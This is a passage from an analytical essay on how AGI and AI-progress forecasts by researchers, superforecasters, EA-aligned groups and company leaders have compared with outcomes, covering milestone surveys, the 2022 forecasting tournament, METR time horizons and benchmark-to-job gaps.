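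The same test applies to EA-aligned forecasters. If the 59 Summit attendees were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 2, their agreement would multiply the odds of AGI in the early 2030s by more than 500 quadrillion, which nobody believes. They had read many of the same reports and probably relied on some of the same forecasters, so their agreement counts as perhaps a handful of independent opinions. The national security professionals who gave almost the same date add more evidence than another 59 people from the same circles would, though their survey also had some ties to the AI safety world.

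A list of people who agree also leaves out everyone who could have agreed and didn't. Suppose a scientist has a 10% chance of giving a public warning if a claim is true and a 5% chance if it is false. Each warning then has a likelihood ratio of 2, so five warnings on their own have a combined ratio of 32 in favor of the claim. But if they came from a group of 100 scientists, the 95 who said nothing each have a ratio of 0.90 / 0.95, and multiplying all 100 ratios together gives about 0.19. The evidence as a whole makes the claim less likely, because five warnings out of 100 is what we should expect if the claim is false.

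In practice, silence is harder to interpret, because most scientists have never considered when AGI will arrive. People also tend to state beliefs that they think others don't hold. AI Impacts expects this to fill books and articles with both very early and very late dates, while people with ordinary expectations publish nothing. Surveys like ESPAI and LEAP also collect answers from people who would never have written an article or signed a letter.

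## How the forecasts have turned out

A group can hold an unusual opinion and still be right. Nobody can yet check a forecast of AGI in 2033 or 2057, but the dates set for many smaller predictions about AI have passed since 2016. The results give some idea of who was roughly right about the speed of AI progress.

### AI researchers' milestones

In 2016 AI Impacts asked researchers when they expected AI to reach 32 specific milestones, as well as HLMI, and it repeated the questions in 2022. In a 2023 article for Asterisk, Scott Alexander compared the median answers with what had actually happened.

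| Milestone | Date given in 2016 | Date given in 2022 | When AI did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players at the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | not by 2023 |
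| Beat the best Go players after practising on only as many games as they have played | 2024 or 2025 | 2032 | not by 2023 |
| Prove new theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | not by 2023 |

Alexander judged the 2016 answers "just right". He counted six milestones that the researchers had expected too early and six too late, and only Angry Birds fell outside their 90% range. He also warned that deciding when AI first reached a milestone is hard and subjective.

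Grading early also biases the results. In 2023, a milestone forecast for 2026 could count only if AI had already reached it, so every such entry made the researchers' forecasts look too late. Counting the milestones that were due separately from those that were not avoids this bias. By 2023, 11 of the 32 median dates had arrived, and AI had reached five of those milestones, close to the half expected if the medians were accurate. AI had also reached six of the 21 that were not yet due.

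The 2016 answers look worse now, at least for mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). So the theorems that researchers expected in 2066 came about 40 years early. Even in the December 2024 ESPAI, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem of that kind in about 2054.

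The 2022 answers were already poor when Alexander graded them. Nine milestones had come earlier than the researchers expected, eight of them outside the 90% range, and none had come on time or late. Some questions were about things AI had already done. For example, a program called Pluribus had beaten champion poker players in 2019, yet the median answer for poker was 2027.

Alexander considered whether such questions had confused people. To check, he looked at five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey ended. The researchers had expected these to take between four and ten years. They were also bad at predicting which tasks AI would manage first, since the correlation between the expected and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2.

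He suspected that respondents choose a wait that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. In both surveys they put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, medium-sounding ones five to ten years away and hard-sounding ones about fifty years away. If they had kept the same waits, every predicted date would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022, but the date for the median milestone moved three years. If he is right, the 2016 researchers were partly lucky, because AI happened to reach the medium-sounding tasks when they had predicted.

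This evidence weakens the argument that effective altruists should have adopted AI researchers' HLMI dates because the researchers know the technology best. It doesn't prove that those dates are too late.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made predictions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Participants worked through four stages, partly in teams, and the institute rewarded them for accuracy and for written reasons that helped others forecast better. They last changed their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

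The institute asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by a given year. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median answers.

| Group | Number who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

These are small groups, and the answers depended heavily on the question. The smaller group had given AGI a 20.5% chance by 2050, but in a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave it only a 13% chance by 2070. That survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or AI that changed the world just as profoundly.

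By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to what AI later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
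| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters missed by more on every question. If we treat each group as a single forecaster and the four results as independent, multiplying the four ratios gives a factor of about 65 in favour of the domain experts. But all four results came from rapid improvement in the same kind of language model, so they are closer to one or two pieces of evidence than to four, and a factor of between two and ten is more reasonable.

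The superforecasters did better than the domain experts on some other topics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both had expected green technology to advance faster than it did. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and domain experts $3.50. Assuming that things change slowly makes forecasts about hydrogen more accurate, but it leads forecasters to underestimate progress in language models.

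Individual forecasters in the tournament did no better, on average, than a simple formula that extended the current trend. People who forecast the short-run questions well were about as worried about long-run risks as people who forecast them badly, so the scores aren't evidence for either side of the argument about danger. The tournament's next test is in 2030, when the AGI question, to which superforecasters gave 1% and AI experts gave 9%, will resolve.

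### How long a task AI can do

METR measures AI systems by the length of task they can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then has an AI attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If *T* is the time a task takes a person, the AI's chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*T* / *h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time, and *b* is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is always shorter. An AI with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours if *b* is 1, and about 48 minutes if *b* is 0.6. Anyone who compares an 80% forecast with a 50% measurement will therefore think AI is far ahead of schedule when it may not be.

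In spring 2026 LEAP's organisers asked panelists how long the best 80% horizon would be at the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May METR published a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Nearly all the growth that the median expert expected by the end of the year had therefore happened before the survey closed.

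Newer figures at the 80% level are estimates, not METR measurements. In his November article, Naam compares real work at AI companies with task lengths converted from a general index of AI ability. His comparisons imply an 80% horizon of roughly six to nine hours on METR's scale. If that is right, AI has passed every group's forecast for 2026 and may already have reached eight hours, which LEAP's median expert expected around 2030 and its median superforecaster around 2028.

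METR's November update can't show whether this forecast was right. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours, but at 50% success and on a new, harder set of tasks.

The measurements are less precise than they look. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the time horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person normally differs from another, the horizons would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The true value behind a measured horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes could then be anywhere from about 80 minutes to seven hours.

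A tenfold increase in task length also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### Todd's scorecard

Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours, published a broader comparison on 24 October 2026. Looking back over 18 months, he concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. He found that AI experts had done better but had still expected progress to be too slow. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and he thought a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

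He graded his own forecasts too. In 2025, as a member of LEAP's panel, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. Most people's forecasts were lower, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He expected AI to score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, and it scored 53% a year early. He also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous open mathematics problem by December 2027.

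Todd is EA-aligned and argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he has a reason to conclude that sceptics expected progress to be too slow. Much of his evidence also comes from benchmarks and revenue, which AI companies concentrate on improving. He does report that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now, which is a success for the cautious side. He also published his own wrong forecasts, which makes his account more believable than if he had listed only other people's.

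### Early dates that failed or slipped

People in and around EA have erred in the other direction, by expecting AGI too early. In 2017 a couple of leading safety researchers were arguing that AGI might be five years away, but it had not arrived by the end of 2022. One of the eight FHI staff whose forecasts Toby Ord collected that year had a median of 2024. AGI still hasn't arrived, which counts against that forecast but doesn't refute it.

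The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a much broader accusation in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that forecasts from the people most afraid of AI have been "nearly without exception, wrong". Marcus has long thought predictions of imminent AGI were wrong. But Mock's main example is political. Worried people, Mock says, did not foresee how the United States government would behave once it wanted the technology. Neither writer lists dated forecasts with their results, so the accusation is hard to compare with Todd's numbers.

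AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives such a list. By September it had graded five well-known predictions and found one success, that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four failures were Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most. Three of the four failures came from company leaders, which fits Todd's six-to-18-month rule, and the fourth came from Hinton, who is not an effective altruist.

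The best-known forecast from the AI safety world is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo's group published in April 2025. By August, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had moved later, to about 2030, but in 2026 the group moved its dates earlier. Two large changes in under two years suggest that these dates are imprecise.

The scenario's details have been more accurate than the slip suggests. The group estimates that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario described, and Todd considers it one of the most accurate forecasts. It underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

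The scenario did much worse on the length of tasks in real work. According to Naam, it had AI completing software tasks by now that take a person months. He estimates that AI can complete tasks of about nine minutes in actual work inside Google and about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, at 80% success, after adjusting for tasks that were unclear or impossible. By that measure, the scenario's task length was more than a hundred times too long. Some of the difference comes from how task length is measured, since an expert who knows a project can finish in minutes what takes a newcomer hours. Naam acknowledges that the group had warned of such a gap.

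One of the main inputs to EA's most influential forecast was badly wrong, which pushed the forecast towards later dates. Cotra assumed in her 2020 model that better algorithms would make computation about 30% more effective each year, but Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the real figure at about 200%. A thousandfold improvement takes 26 years at 30% a year and a little over six at 200%. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model. Whether her forecast of 2050 was too late depends on when AGI arrives.

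In 2026, some safety researchers still underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's investigators had not expected much acceleration either, until they estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled. EA-aligned forecasters have therefore both overestimated and underestimated AI progress, whereas superforecasters have mostly underestimated it.

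### From benchmarks to AGI

Fast progress on tests is a reason to expect AGI sooner, but it is hard to tell how much sooner. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate every job. The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people who are new to a project, and an experienced employee gets far more done in eight hours. Nearly all the tasks involve software. They also have clear instructions and answers a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score.

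AI did much worse on METR's tests of judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train AI heavily on mathematics and programming because a computer can mark the answers, which is one reason scores in those subjects rose so much faster than forecasters expected.

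Tests on real work have had similar results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, which included the two that lead Epoch's index of AI ability, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents at the company completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

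Hinton's failed prediction about radiologists shows how a correct forecast about a task can lead to a wrong one about a job. In 2016 he said that radiologists would no longer be reading scans within about five years. There are now around a hundred federally approved AI systems for interpreting scans, but hospitals still need radiologists. In an interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he explains that cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, and that he had based his idea of the job on a former student who only read scans.

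Definitions of AGI make this problem worse because they depend on the work AI is slowest to master. Suppose AI masters nine of the ten kinds of work in an occupation by 2028 and the tenth in 2045. LEAP's definition requires AI to do at least 90% of the useful tasks in every non-physical occupation, so if the tenth kind makes up a fifth of those tasks, AI can't meet the definition until 2045. Forecasters whose dates for the first nine were five years too late may still be right about the tenth.

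The tenth could also come sooner than it seems. Naam's estimates put METR-style horizons at about 33 times the length of the tasks that AI completes reliably inside OpenAI. If that ratio stayed fixed, real work would be only about five doublings behind the benchmark, or 18 months at the rate of one doubling every 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues report. Naam thinks the ratio is growing, which would mean the delay is growing too. But OpenAI's agents are improving at real work. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.
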